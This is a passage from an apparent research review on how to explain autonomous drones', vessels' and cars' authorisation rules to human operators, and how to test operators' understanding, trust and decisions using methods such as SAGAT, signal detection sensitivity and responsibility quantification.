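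Military writers still emphasise the person who authorises a mission. In a US monograph, Deveraux (2026) identifies a gap in Department of War policy on the use of lethal autonomous weapons and proposes a framework with four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Under this framework, operators answer for the missions they authorise. For that to be fair, they would need to see the authority and the restrictions before launch, in a form they could understand. The advisor was meant to solve this part of the problem.

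### Revealing detail in layers

The RECITAL display is based on construal level theory, from social psychology. The theory holds that people prefer abstract information about things that are distant from them in time, space or relevance, and concrete information about things that are close. McDermott and Folds therefore tell the story of a mission at six levels, with maps and spoken narration. The first level lasts at most ten seconds and the second at most 30 seconds. The third usually takes less than five minutes, the fourth less than 30 minutes and the fifth less than an hour. The sixth holds technical details that few people will want.

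In the mine hunt described earlier, the first level already includes the restriction that the borrowed drone, RQ-X, will not enter the Iranian no-fly zone. The second level adds who controls the drone and when. The USS San Diego hands it over at midnight and must have it back by 3:40. An operator on the USS Coronado who wanted to extend the search could see that the ship's authority over the drone would end, and whom to ask for more time.

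Level four introduces another important rule, which bars drones from carrying out reconnaissance below 10,000 feet within ten nautical miles of the Iranian coast. Level five adds that the Coronado's own drone must fly at 2,000 feet or lower to detect mines, and that one corner of the search area is about nine and a half nautical miles from an island's coast. Together, these facts mean that the Coronado's drone could not lawfully search that corner under its orders. The narration presents the facts together but does not state the conclusion, so the operator has to work it out. The operator would also need to find the working altitude of RQ-X, since the 2,000-foot limit applies to the drone it replaced.

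Displays that layer information by level of detail suit a planner who has an evening to prepare. They work less well for an operator whose drone has just turned back, because the rule that made it turn back may be in the middle of a half-hour briefing. If that was an altitude rule, a link to it from the drone's position on the map would be quicker.

McDermott and Folds describe something similar for another problem. RQ-X finds a suspected mine near the boundary of a forbidden area, but neither the drone nor its operator has a map precise enough to show which side the mine is on. The drone destroys the mine, which turns out to be inside the forbidden area, and causes an international incident. Under RECITAL, the operator's map would show an alert for that mine and the drone would hand control back to the operator, who could then look for better satellite data. The display would need to show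 that it is uncertain whether the system has authority, which a green or red mark would hide.

McDermott and Folds call the work "highly conceptual". They built a simple simulation of the display and do not report a test with users.

### Asking questions in a chat window

MIRIAM lets operators type questions about underwater vehicles, which often have poor communications and spend long periods out of sight. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University developed it with the company SeeByte, and it runs beside SeeByte's map display. Offshore Technology reports that the first prototype was tested with real vehicles in a Scottish loch. The research had some defence funding, but the published examples concern surveys, not weapons.

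*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) includes an example in which an operator notices that a vehicle has not used GPS to check its position for some time and asks why. MIRIAM replies that the vehicle is "not allowed to do GPS fixes" during its journey to the next point, and marks the answer "high confidence". The operator can infer that the restriction will end when the vehicle arrives. The reply does not include the reason for the restriction or the name of anyone who could lift it.

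MIRIAM's reasons come from an expert's explanations rather than the vehicle's own rules. The expert watched recordings of missions and explained aloud what the vehicles were doing, and the researchers turned those explanations into a decision tree. When an operator asks a question, MIRIAM compares the tree with the latest data from the vehicle and lists the likely reasons. It describes a probability above 80% as high confidence, 40% to 80% as medium and anything lower as low.

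This method works with any kind of control software, including software too complex to interpret directly. But if engineers change a vehicle's rules and nobody updates the tree, MIRIAM may give the old reason with high confidence, because the rating measures only how well the data fit the expert's account.

*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 21 people who worked with underwater vehicles or their software. Each person watched three videos of missions with questions and answers, and saw one of three styles of explanation. After each video, they rated how much the explanations had improved their understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7.

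| Style of explanation | How the vehicles work | What they were doing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | 5.05 | 5.57 | 76.7% |
| One detailed reason | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68.4% |
| Several short reasons | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72.0% |

Several short reasons produced significantly higher ratings of understanding than either alternative. The differences in trust were not significant.

The result is less certain than it looks. With seven people in each group, one reported test statistic (17.8) would be about the largest possible and would require the three groups' scores not to overlap at all, but the averages and spreads show that they overlapped a great deal. The analysis therefore appears to have counted each person's ratings of the three videos as if they came from different people, which makes differences look more reliable than they are. Participants also judged their own understanding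 and did not have to operate anything. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020), a later paper by members of the team, describes the improvement as marginal.

When MIRIAM gives several short reasons, they are alternatives. A vehicle may be rising to get a GPS fix or to reach a safer depth, and the software cannot determine which. When an action fails on two conditions, as with the harbour drone that has a lapsed approval and a swimmer nearby, both reasons are true and the operator has to deal with both. A display that lists reasons needs to make clear whether only one of them applies or all of them do.

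In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) asked 16 people questions about a simulated mission while they used MIRIAM and the map together. All 16 worked for the map's manufacturer. The researchers wanted experts, who are scarce, so they ran an observational study in which everyone did the same task. They concluded that chat can improve situation awareness compared with graphics alone, but the support for this is limited because no separate group used only the map.

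A later version of MIRIAM, described by Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, comes closer to explaining authorisation. It advises operators on which robot to send, based on standard operating procedures as well as the robots' abilities. But the example explanation they give is still about ability, saying that a robot cannot inspect an area if it has a low battery or no camera.

### From blocking flights to warning pilots

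Consumer drones offer a civilian comparison, with far more users and much simpler rules. The Chinese manufacturer DJI used to stop its drones from entering certain areas in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025, the flight apps for most of its products would show these "Restricted Zones" as "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots would receive a warning and then decide whether to fly in. The places affected included airports, power plants and the White House, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. DJI had made similar changes in the European Union the year before.

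The update also replaced DJI's own map data with official data from the US Federal Aviation Administration. When DJI set the boundaries, a blocked pilot could not tell from the block alone whether the law prohibited the flight or only DJI did. The new warnings reflect the regulator's rules.

DJI defends the change by arguing that the system is meant to educate operators, not to enforce rules, and that the change returns control to them. The argument is strongest for pilots whose official permission isn't recorded in the drone's software, such as a rescue team working near an airport. They can continue after a warning, whereas they would have had to resolve a block with the manufacturer.

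The warning now has to keep pilots without permission out of restricted zones, as the block used to. If it shows only that a zone is restricted, pilots may wrongly conclude that they are free to enter, because the drone still flies. They would need to know which restriction applies, whether it is in force at that hour, and who could authorise the flight.

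## How can one test whether an operator has understood the rules?

A test has to measure an operator's satisfaction, understanding, trust and decisions separately. An operator can like an explanation without understanding the rule behind it, understand the rule but distrust the drone, or trust the drone and approve an action they should have stopped. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes that satisfying explanations improve understanding, which then improves trust and performance. The paper presents these links as hypotheses, so a study should test them instead of measuring only satisfaction and assuming the rest follows.

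### Satisfaction, trust and workload

Hoffman and colleagues developed a widely used satisfaction scale. After working with a system, people rate statements about its explanation, for example that it has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for their goals. The researchers checked the scale by asking eight volunteers to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations scored higher on average (42.75 against 30.00), but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. The bad explanations were sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements, so the check doesn't show whether people would also give low ratings to a clear, complete explanation that was wrong, which is the kind most likely to mislead an operator.

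The scale also overlaps with trust. In the version used in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), two of the eight statements are about whether the explanation shows how accurate and how trustworthy the system is.

People are poor judges of their own understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) describes research by Chromik et al. in which people rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. Researchers should therefore record satisfaction before they test knowledge, or the test will change the ratings.

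The most common measure of trust in AI research is a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Researchers usually add up the answers into a single score. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and fill in the questionnaire. The answers fitted two separate scales, trust and distrust, better than one. Researchers who use a single score could therefore miss that an operator relies on the drone but remains wary of it.

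Even two scores do not show whether trust is calibrated. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where this is justified, so the questions should measure trust in the drone's clock separately from trust in its ability to spot swimmers. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend measuring trust repeatedly, because one rating at the end cannot show how trust changed after a mistake.

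Workload ratings show how demanding operators find an explanation. On the standard form, NASA-TLX, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. But a low score may mean that the display made the decision easier or that the operator stopped checking.

### Questions about the rules

Hoffman and colleagues list many ways to test a person's mental model, which is their understanding of how something works. These include asking people to explain the system, draw a diagram, find mistakes in an explanation, or predict what the system will do. They recommend using more than one method because the results can disagree. In one study they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams did not make better predictions. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

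Prediction is quick and easy to score. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* provides a civilian precedent from driving. Participants predicted a self-driving car's actions before and after an explanation, and rated their confidence in each prediction. For authorisation, the questions also need to cover the failed condition and the person who can change it. A test for the harbour drone might begin like this:

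*The duty officer approved zone entry 25 minutes ago. The drone will reach the zone in eight minutes. The nearest swimmer is 120 metres from its path and is not moving.*

| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Will the drone be allowed to enter when it arrives? | No | The operator checked the approval now, not on arrival |
| Which condition will fail? | The approval will be 33 minutes old, over the 30-minute limit | The operator guessed the outcome |
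| Who can lift the restriction? | The duty officer | The operator would call the wrong person or override the drone |
| If the duty officer renews the approval now but the swimmer moves to within 90 metres, may the drone enter? | No | The operator thinks an approval overrides every other rule |
| Who can lift the swimmer restriction? | Nobody named in the rules | The operator thinks the duty officer can waive any rule |

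An operator who guesses on the first question will be right half the time, so a correct prediction should earn full marks only if the operator also names the condition. Some cases should include two failed conditions, with a separate mark for naming each. Confidence ratings help to distinguish operators who are unsure, and would probably check, from those who are sure but wrong.

The test cases should be new to the operator, who should answer some of them without the display. Otherwise, the operator could score well by copying the reason off the screen. A good score would then show that the display is readable, which is useful to know, but not that the operator could cope if the display were wrong or missing.

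Shymanski cites Buçinca et al., who argue that neither subjective ratings nor mental-model tests predict well how people perform with an AI system, and recommend measuring the performance of the person and the system together. This is a good reason not to use a knowledge test as a substitute for measuring decisions, but a knowledge test can help explain bad ones. If operators approve a forbidden entry, the designer needs to know whether they misunderstood the rule or ran out of time.

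### Questions during a mission

A written test gives operators time to think and draws their attention to the relevant facts, which they would have to notice themselves during a mission. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests whether operators notice such facts by freezing a simulation, blanking the displays and asking about the situation. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* recommends freezing the simulation at random moments and asking clear, relevant questions whose answers are plainly right or wrong.

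In the harbour, the researcher could ask how old the approval is (perception), whether the drone may enter the zone now (understanding), and what it will do when it reaches the boundary (anticipation). Without such questions, most of a study's evidence about awareness is indirect. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five experiments that varied how much an autonomous system revealed about its reasoning and plans, and found that only one had measured situation awareness.

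Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews covering 38 measurement tools. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, and they suggest it as current best practice, although the reviews also raised concerns about how easy it is to use. Researchers disagree about whether SAGAT's freezes disturb the operator. Endsley, who developed SAGAT, found in two studies that they did not. Other researchers varied the pauses and the blank screens separately and found that both affected awareness and workload.

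Blanking the screens is a particular problem for questions about authorisation, because an operator who can find the approval time on the screen in two seconds may not need to remember it, but would fail a question about it. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids this by asking questions while the simulation runs and the displays stay on. The time an operator takes to answer then indicates how easily they can find the fact, though answering adds to their work. Neither blanking the screens nor using SPAM shows what the operator would do with the information.

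### Scoring decisions

The most direct evidence comes from records of which actions operators approve and which they stop. These records depend on both how well operators can tell wrong actions from right ones and how readily they stop an action. Signal detection theory separates these two factors, called sensitivity and response bias. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using the theory to study how people detect AI errors. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used it in two online experiments on how the design of information affects error detection.

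Suppose, in an invented test, that the harbour drone proposes 100 actions. Experts have decided beforehand that the operator should stop 40 of them and allow 60. Operators with a permission list stop 20 of the 40 wrong actions, and also stop 6 of the 60 right ones. Operators with explanations stop 30 of the 40, and again 6 of the 60. The researcher then works out the sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), in three steps:

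1. **Find the two rates.** With the list, the hit rate (the share of wrong actions stopped) is 20/40 = 0.50. The false-alarm rate (the share of right actions stopped) is 6/60 = 0.10. With explanations, the rates are 30/40 = 0.75 and 6/60 = 0.10.
2. **Convert each rate to a z-score.** This is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that share of the curve below it. The z-scores for 0.50, 0.75 and 0.10 are 0, 0.674 and −1.282.
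3. **Subtract the z-score of the false-alarm rate from that of the hit rate.** For the list, *d′* = 0 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.28. For explanations, *d′* = 0.674 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.96.

The theory assumes that each action gives the operator an impression of how suspicious it is, and that these impressions vary around an average. *d′* is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average for wrong actions and the average for right ones. If *d′* is 0, the operator cannot tell wrong actions from right ones.

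The table adds two more invented groups. One has a display that gives frequent warnings, and the other stops 35% of all actions at random.

| | Permission list | Explanation | Frequent warnings | Random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped (of 40) | 20 | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| Right actions stopped (of 60) | 6 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.28 | 1.96 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 84% | 75% | 53% |
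| Agreement with the drone | 74% | 64% | 55% | 65% |

The drone proposed every action, so operators agreed with it whenever they let it proceed. Agreement was ten points lower with explanations than with the list because operators caught ten more of the drone's mistakes. The random group agreed about as often as the group with explanations, even though it did not know which actions were wrong. Some studies use agreement as their only measure of trust, according to the review *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*. Here, that measure would show that explanations had reduced trust, but not that they had improved decisions.

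The number of mistakes caught can also mislead. Operators who get frequent warnings catch as many mistakes as those who get explanations, but mostly because they stop more actions of every kind, including correct ones. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell mistakes from correct actions, is barely better than that of operators given the list. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same point about research on how attention declines over time, where detection rates alone can hide a change in response bias.

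The percentage of correct decisions shows the benefit of explanations in this example, but it depends heavily on how many actions are wrong. If only five in 100 were wrong, an operator who approved everything would score 95%.

The difference of 0.67 in sensitivity between the list and the explanation could easily be chance if each figure came from one operator, because its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.5. Researchers need many operators, with a separate *d′* for each. They also need to make a small correction to any rate of 0 or 1, which has no z-score. A common correction is to count half an error, so that no false alarms in 60 becomes 0.5/60.

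*d′* also treats all mistakes of the same kind alike, although wrongly approving a strike is far worse than wrongly approving a flight over a moored ship. And an operator can be right to stop an action but have the wrong reason, so after some decisions the researcher should ask the operator which condition failed.

### How much the operator contributes

Operators may decide well only because they copy a reliable system. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much the person adds. For a system that classifies each case before the operator decides, the formula is:

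Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Y is the system's classification and Z is the final outcome. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the system's classification is known. The formula therefore gives the share of the uncertainty that the system does not account for, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the operator.

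For example, suppose software marks 50 actions "allowed" and 50 "forbidden", and the operator follows it in 45 cases of each. Half the actions go ahead, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For either mark, the operator does the opposite 10% of the time, so H(Z | Y) is about 0.47 bits. The operator's responsibility is therefore 47%. It would be 0% if they always followed the software, and 100% if they ignored it.

This is causal responsibility, meaning influence on the outcome, and not legal or moral responsibility. It also does not measure good judgement. An operator who tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who always did the opposite of the software's advice would score 0%, because the advice would still predict every outcome. In the invented harbour test, all four groups would score 100%, since the drone proposed every action and its classification never varied. To use the measure, a researcher needs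 a mixture of permissions and refusals.

The model assumes that the behaviour of the person and the system is stable over time, which is doubtful while operators are still learning from explanations. It also leaves out the time available for a decision, so an operator who must approve each attack can get the same score as one who only has a chance to stop it.

When Douer and Meyer apply the model to weapons, they also assume that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the system is, shares its designers' values and has independent information about the target. Under these assumptions, the operator's responsibility falls below 20% once the system's sensitivity is more than double the operator's. An operator who sees only the drone's camera picture would not have independent information.

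People can contribute more to a decision than they should. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students sort rectangles into intact and defective "products" with help from software. For students who had a hard version of the task and accurate software, the ideal responsibility was 12%, but the measured responsibility was 46%. The students and software together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the software alone, so the students would have done better by following the software. A commander can treat a very low responsibility score as a warning that approval has become a formality, but a higher score is not necessarily better.

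### A sound experiment

A good experiment would compare a display with no explanation, one with a permission list and one with a full explanation. The group with no explanation is necessary because any display may look good to experts with nothing to compare it with, as in the 2018 exercise with the Authority Pathway. The permission list should be well written, with time limits and the names of those who can give approval. Otherwise, the full explanation might produce better results only because its wording is more complete.

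Each group would face three kinds of case. In the harbour, they might look like this:

| Case | What has happened | What the explanation shows | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | The approval is 10 minutes old and no swimmer is near | "Approval is 10 minutes old; the limit is 30. No swimmer within 100 metres." | Allow entry |
| Wrong rule | The encoder entered a limit of 60 minutes instead of 30, and the approval is 42 minutes old | "Approval is 42 minutes old; the limit is 60. No swimmer within 100 metres." | Stop the drone |
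| Wrong fact | The drone's camera has missed a swimmer 80 metres away | "Approval is 10 minutes old; the limit is 30. No swimmer within 100 metres." | Stop the drone |

If the drone were always right, operators could score perfectly by approving everything, and the experiment would reward blind trust. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021) reports that displaying expected results may cause people to over-trust an unreliable system.

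Operators must also have a way to discover each mistake. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether people can use it to verify the system's answer. All three groups of operators therefore need the same training, which should teach the real 30-minute limit, and the same additional view of the water, such as a camera on the pier.

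Each kind of mistake can have its own *d′*, calculated from its hit rate and the false-alarm rate on the correct cases. Suppose that 20 of the 40 wrong actions in the invented test came from wrong rules and 20 from wrong facts. If operators with explanations stopped 18 of the wrong-rule actions and 12 of the wrong-fact actions, *d′* would be about 2.56 for rules but only 1.53 for facts. The overall figure of 1.96 would not show that operators were worse at catching wrong facts. The experiment also needs cases in which the drone wrongly refuses to act. These need a separate score because the right response may be to call the duty officer instead of overriding the drone.

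Time pressure in the test should match the real task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor interfaces and too little viewing time among the obstacles to noticing signs of a problem, so a display that works well when operators have a minute to read it may fail when they have ten seconds. Researchers should decide beforehand how to score an operator who does not answer in time, since not answering stops the drone if it needs approval but lets it proceed if the operator is only supervising.

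The operators should either do the job already or have trained for it and passed a test on the rules. Each should use only one display, because someone who had seen the explanations could remember the conditions when using the list. Every operator can face all three kinds of case, in random order. They should also complete some long sessions in which the drone makes few mistakes, because a drone that is wrong 40% of the time would keep operators alert anyway.

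The number of operators needed depends on how much operators differ from one another. If their true *d′* varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 13 people per display would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.67 in the invented example. Detecting a difference half as large would take nearly 50 per display. The analysis must also treat each operator, not each decision, as the independent unit, which some of the studies described earlier apparently did not do.

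Trained operators are scarce, so an experiment of this size would be expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes checklists as a cheaper alternative. A checklist lets an auditor quickly confirm that operators have been trained and that a stop button exists, but not that they would press it when the drone is wrong. The paper suggests combining the methods, with experiments where a checklist leaves doubt. It also warns that results may not carry over from one setting to another, so a display that passed a test in a harbour would need a new one before being used to authorise weapons.

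## Do explanations improve awareness, trust and decisions?

In several experiments, people made better decisions when an autonomous system showed its reasons or predictions. The effects on awareness and trust are less consistent. Hardly any of these experiments tested explanations of a rule or a limit on the system's authority, and many of the participants were students in simulations. The results therefore apply only indirectly to trained operators and authorisation rules.

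### Three levels of transparency

Much of this research uses a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort what an interface can show into three levels. For the harbour drone, they might look like this:

| Level | What the interface shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and plans to do | "Stopping at the zone boundary" |
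| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | "Approval is 42 minutes old; the limit is 30" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain this is | "Boat will probably be out of sight in four minutes" |

The levels are modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but they describe what is on the screen rather than what a person knows. Endsley's levels also build on one another, whereas an interface can show level 3 without level 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected result. That would be a poor choice for a refusal, because the harbour operator would learn that the drone is stopping and will soon lose the boat, but not that a call to the duty officer could get it moving again.

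Reasons for authorisation belong at level 2, because it includes constraints. Few experiments test the effect of reasons separately. Researchers usually add the levels cumulatively, so the effect appears only in a comparison between level 1 alone and levels 1 and 2 together. The reasons in these experiments are mostly about things like fog, terrain or battery power.

Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to always increase trust. If an interface shows that a system is unreliable, operators should trust it less.

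### Watching a squad robot

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the model with 45 students, who watched a simulated ground robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. Each student saw one of three displays. The simplest had icons for the state of the robot's sensing, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The second added coloured zones for conditions that could affect these, such as enemy shelling, radio jamming or rough ground. The third also showed the predicted amount of each resource the robot would have left at the end, and faded the uncertain zones.

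The students answered questions about the robot during six scenarios, and filled in trust questionnaires before and after.

| | Status only | With reasons | With reasons, predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to four questions that every group could answer | 78.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Correct answers about why a resource had dropped | 30.8% | 85.5% | 79.2% |
| Trust before and after | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
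| Workload score | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

The large difference in the second row means less than it appears to, because the simplest display did not show why resources dropped. Boyce and colleagues considered the question unfair to that group and left it out of the main comparison. On the questions everyone could answer, the averages barely differed. The overall pattern of answers did differ between groups (p = .014), but no single question showed a significant difference.

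Trust rose only in the group that saw reasons without predictions, and the change in trust differed significantly between the groups (p = .045). A second questionnaire, on trust in robots, showed no significant difference (p = .677). Workload did not differ significantly either. The students had no decisions to make about the robot, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the displays would have helped them supervise it.

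*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) reports a later experiment with clearer results. Participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the robot, and each of them used four versions of its display. The first showed the robot's actions, surroundings and resources. The second added the main reason for its actions, such as saving time, and the third added its predictions. The fourth also showed how uncertain its information was.

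*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of several Army-funded projects, reports that people understood the robot's reasoning better with the third display than with the second. They also predicted its actions better and trusted it more with the third display than with either of the first two. The choice of display accounted for roughly 6% to 10% of the variation in these measures. Workload did not differ between displays, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* describes the same advantage for displays with predictions.

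All the reported gains came when the display added predictions, and none came when it added only the motive. Even people's understanding of the robot's reasoning improved only with the predictions, perhaps because a motive such as "saving time" means little until they can see the predicted time saving. A reason for a refusal could have the same weakness if it is given alone. "Approval lapsed" may be more useful if the screen also shows that the drone will wait at the boundary until someone renews the approval.

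### Choosing between plans

In the IMPACT project, funded by the US Department of Defense, software proposes plans for a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles and a person chooses one. Two experiments tested this arrangement with college students defending a simulated base. Unlike the students who watched the squad robot, these students had to make decisions, and the software's advice was sometimes bad.

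The 2018 review summarises both. In the first, Mercado et al. (2016) compared a basic description of each plan with a version that added reasons and a third that also added predictions and their uncertainty. Students made the best decisions with the fullest version. They were more likely to follow the software's advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. They took no longer to decide and reported no more workload.

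In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with three slightly different displays. All three included reasons, one added predictions, and another added predictions and their uncertainty. The fullest display again produced the best decisions without increasing workload, but this time people took significantly longer to decide.

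Both experiments support showing more than a bare recommendation. They provide weaker evidence about the effect of reasons alone, because the best display in each also included predictions and uncertainty. The second experiment could not test what reasons contributed, because even its simplest display included them.

### Reasons that expose wrong advice

A simpler experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of giving reasons. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people, whose average age was 21, guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town. Over three missions, software called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. A commander sent messages saying whether there was activity in the area ahead, so participants could work out which suggestions to reject. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats.

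One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason for it, such as "Dense fog ahead". The third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour or four hours. The sensitivity figures in this table are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average error rates instead of each person's.

| | Suggestion only | Suggestion and reason | Suggestion, reason and age |
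|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Trust score (12–84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Average decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s |

People who saw the reason accepted about two thirds fewer wrong suggestions than people who did not. They rejected only slightly more of the right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. A reason gave them a specific claim to compare with the commander's messages. Of the eight people who accepted every wrong suggestion, six had seen no reasons.

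Showing the age of the information undid much of this benefit. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since fog reported four hours ago may or may not still be there. The harbour drone's message, "approval is 42 minutes old; the limit is 30", might avoid this problem because the limit gives the age a definite meaning. This suggests that designers should show the limit alongside the age.

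Trust was lowest in the group that made the best decisions, though it differed significantly only from trust in the group that also saw the age of the information. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so a little distrust was reasonable. A designer who measured only trust would have picked the display that showed the information's age, and people would have accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions.

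Reasons made no significant difference to how well people understood the situation. People who saw ages noticed more of their surroundings than people who saw only reasons, but they made worse decisions about the route.

In a second experiment, participants could see hazards on both the original route and the suggested one. Reasons then made little difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, and ages again seemed to encourage them to accept. Among people who saw reasons, those whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency about automation did worse than the others. Without reasons, the two groups did equally well. A display that works on average may therefore be a bad choice for some operators, which is a reason to test individual operators as well as the display.

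### Explaining a ship's manoeuvre

Research on autonomous ships comes closer to authorisation, because collision rules are among the reasons for a manoeuvre. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built a display that gives contrastive explanations to the person supervising a ship. It compares the manoeuvre the software proposes with the original route and with an alternative, such as a turn to port. The supervisor can approve the proposal or take control.

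The software gives each possible manoeuvre a set of costs, including the risk of collision, any breach of the collision rules and the change of course. It proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain why it rejected another one, it finds the cost on which the proposal improves most and turns that into a sentence. Suppose, in an invented case, that the costs are as follows:

| Cost | Original route | Proposed turn | Improvement |
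|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Breach of the collision rules | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Change of course | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| Total | 80 | 25 | 55 |

The largest improvement is in the risk of collision, so the explanation would be that the turn keeps the ships further apart, with no mention of the rule. The display shows the rule's number only when compliance makes the biggest difference.

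An explanation that gives a single reason is quick to read, but a supervisor who rejected the turn and kept to the original route would not learn from it that the original route broke a rule. The software also treats a breach as one penalty among several instead of forbidding it, so it could propose breaking a rule if every alternative was worse. An explanation of authorisation would need to name any rule that a manoeuvre breaks, however small its share of the total penalty.

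Four experienced deck officers tried the display by watching videos of four encounters and deciding whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre in each. All four accepted it in the two encounters with a single vessel. In the two encounters with several vessels, one officer declined in one and three declined in the other.

Those three wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that would break a collision rule. They could come to an arrangement with the other ships, which the software could not do, so they had not necessarily misunderstood the explanation. A supervisor in that position needs to know which rule the arrangement would break and whether they have the authority to depart from it.

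The officers rated the explanations as useful, but were less certain that they contained enough information for a decision. Their answers also suggested that the explanations took effort to process. Jose and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations are effective, but the study can't show this because it had no comparison group and did not score the officers' decisions as right or wrong. Their speed was not a fair measure either, since they could pause and rewind the videos. Jose and colleagues warn that the good ratings may partly reflect the novelty of the display.

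One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest providing explanations on request. A simulated search of a collapsed building lends some support to this idea. People who could question the robot did about as well as people with live status icons, and both did better than people with neither.

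The officers also lacked the charts and radar tools that navigators normally use. *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* describes a more realistic setup, in which navigators worked in a full simulator and their usual type of electronic chart displayed advice based on the collision rules.

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested several layers of information on a ship's display. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. However, the layers did not improve all three levels of awareness, and participants tended to make decisions passively. This passivity is a serious drawback in a display for supervisors, whose job is to question the system when necessary.

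Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. They recommend displays that trace a manoeuvre to the collision rule behind it, and propose adjusting what the display explains, and when, to the operator's current mental state. According to the review, unsafe human actions occur mainly during handovers and emergencies. Operators have the least time to read at those moments, so a rule display that works well in calm traffic may not help then.

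The software behind such a display would have to identify the right rule. *Resolving Legal Ambiguities* (Verma, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) encodes the collision rules as a ranked tree, in which a more specific rule takes priority over a more general one. A display could use this tree to show which rule took priority and why, but the method is not evidence that supervisors would make better decisions with that explanation.

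### Explaining why a car hands back control

A car that can drive itself only in certain conditions has to hand control back to the driver when those conditions end. This handover resembles a refusal, because the car stops doing something the driver expected it to do. In a driving simulator, 40 people each experienced three handovers whose causes varied in how obvious they were. Half the participants received an explanation of the cause.

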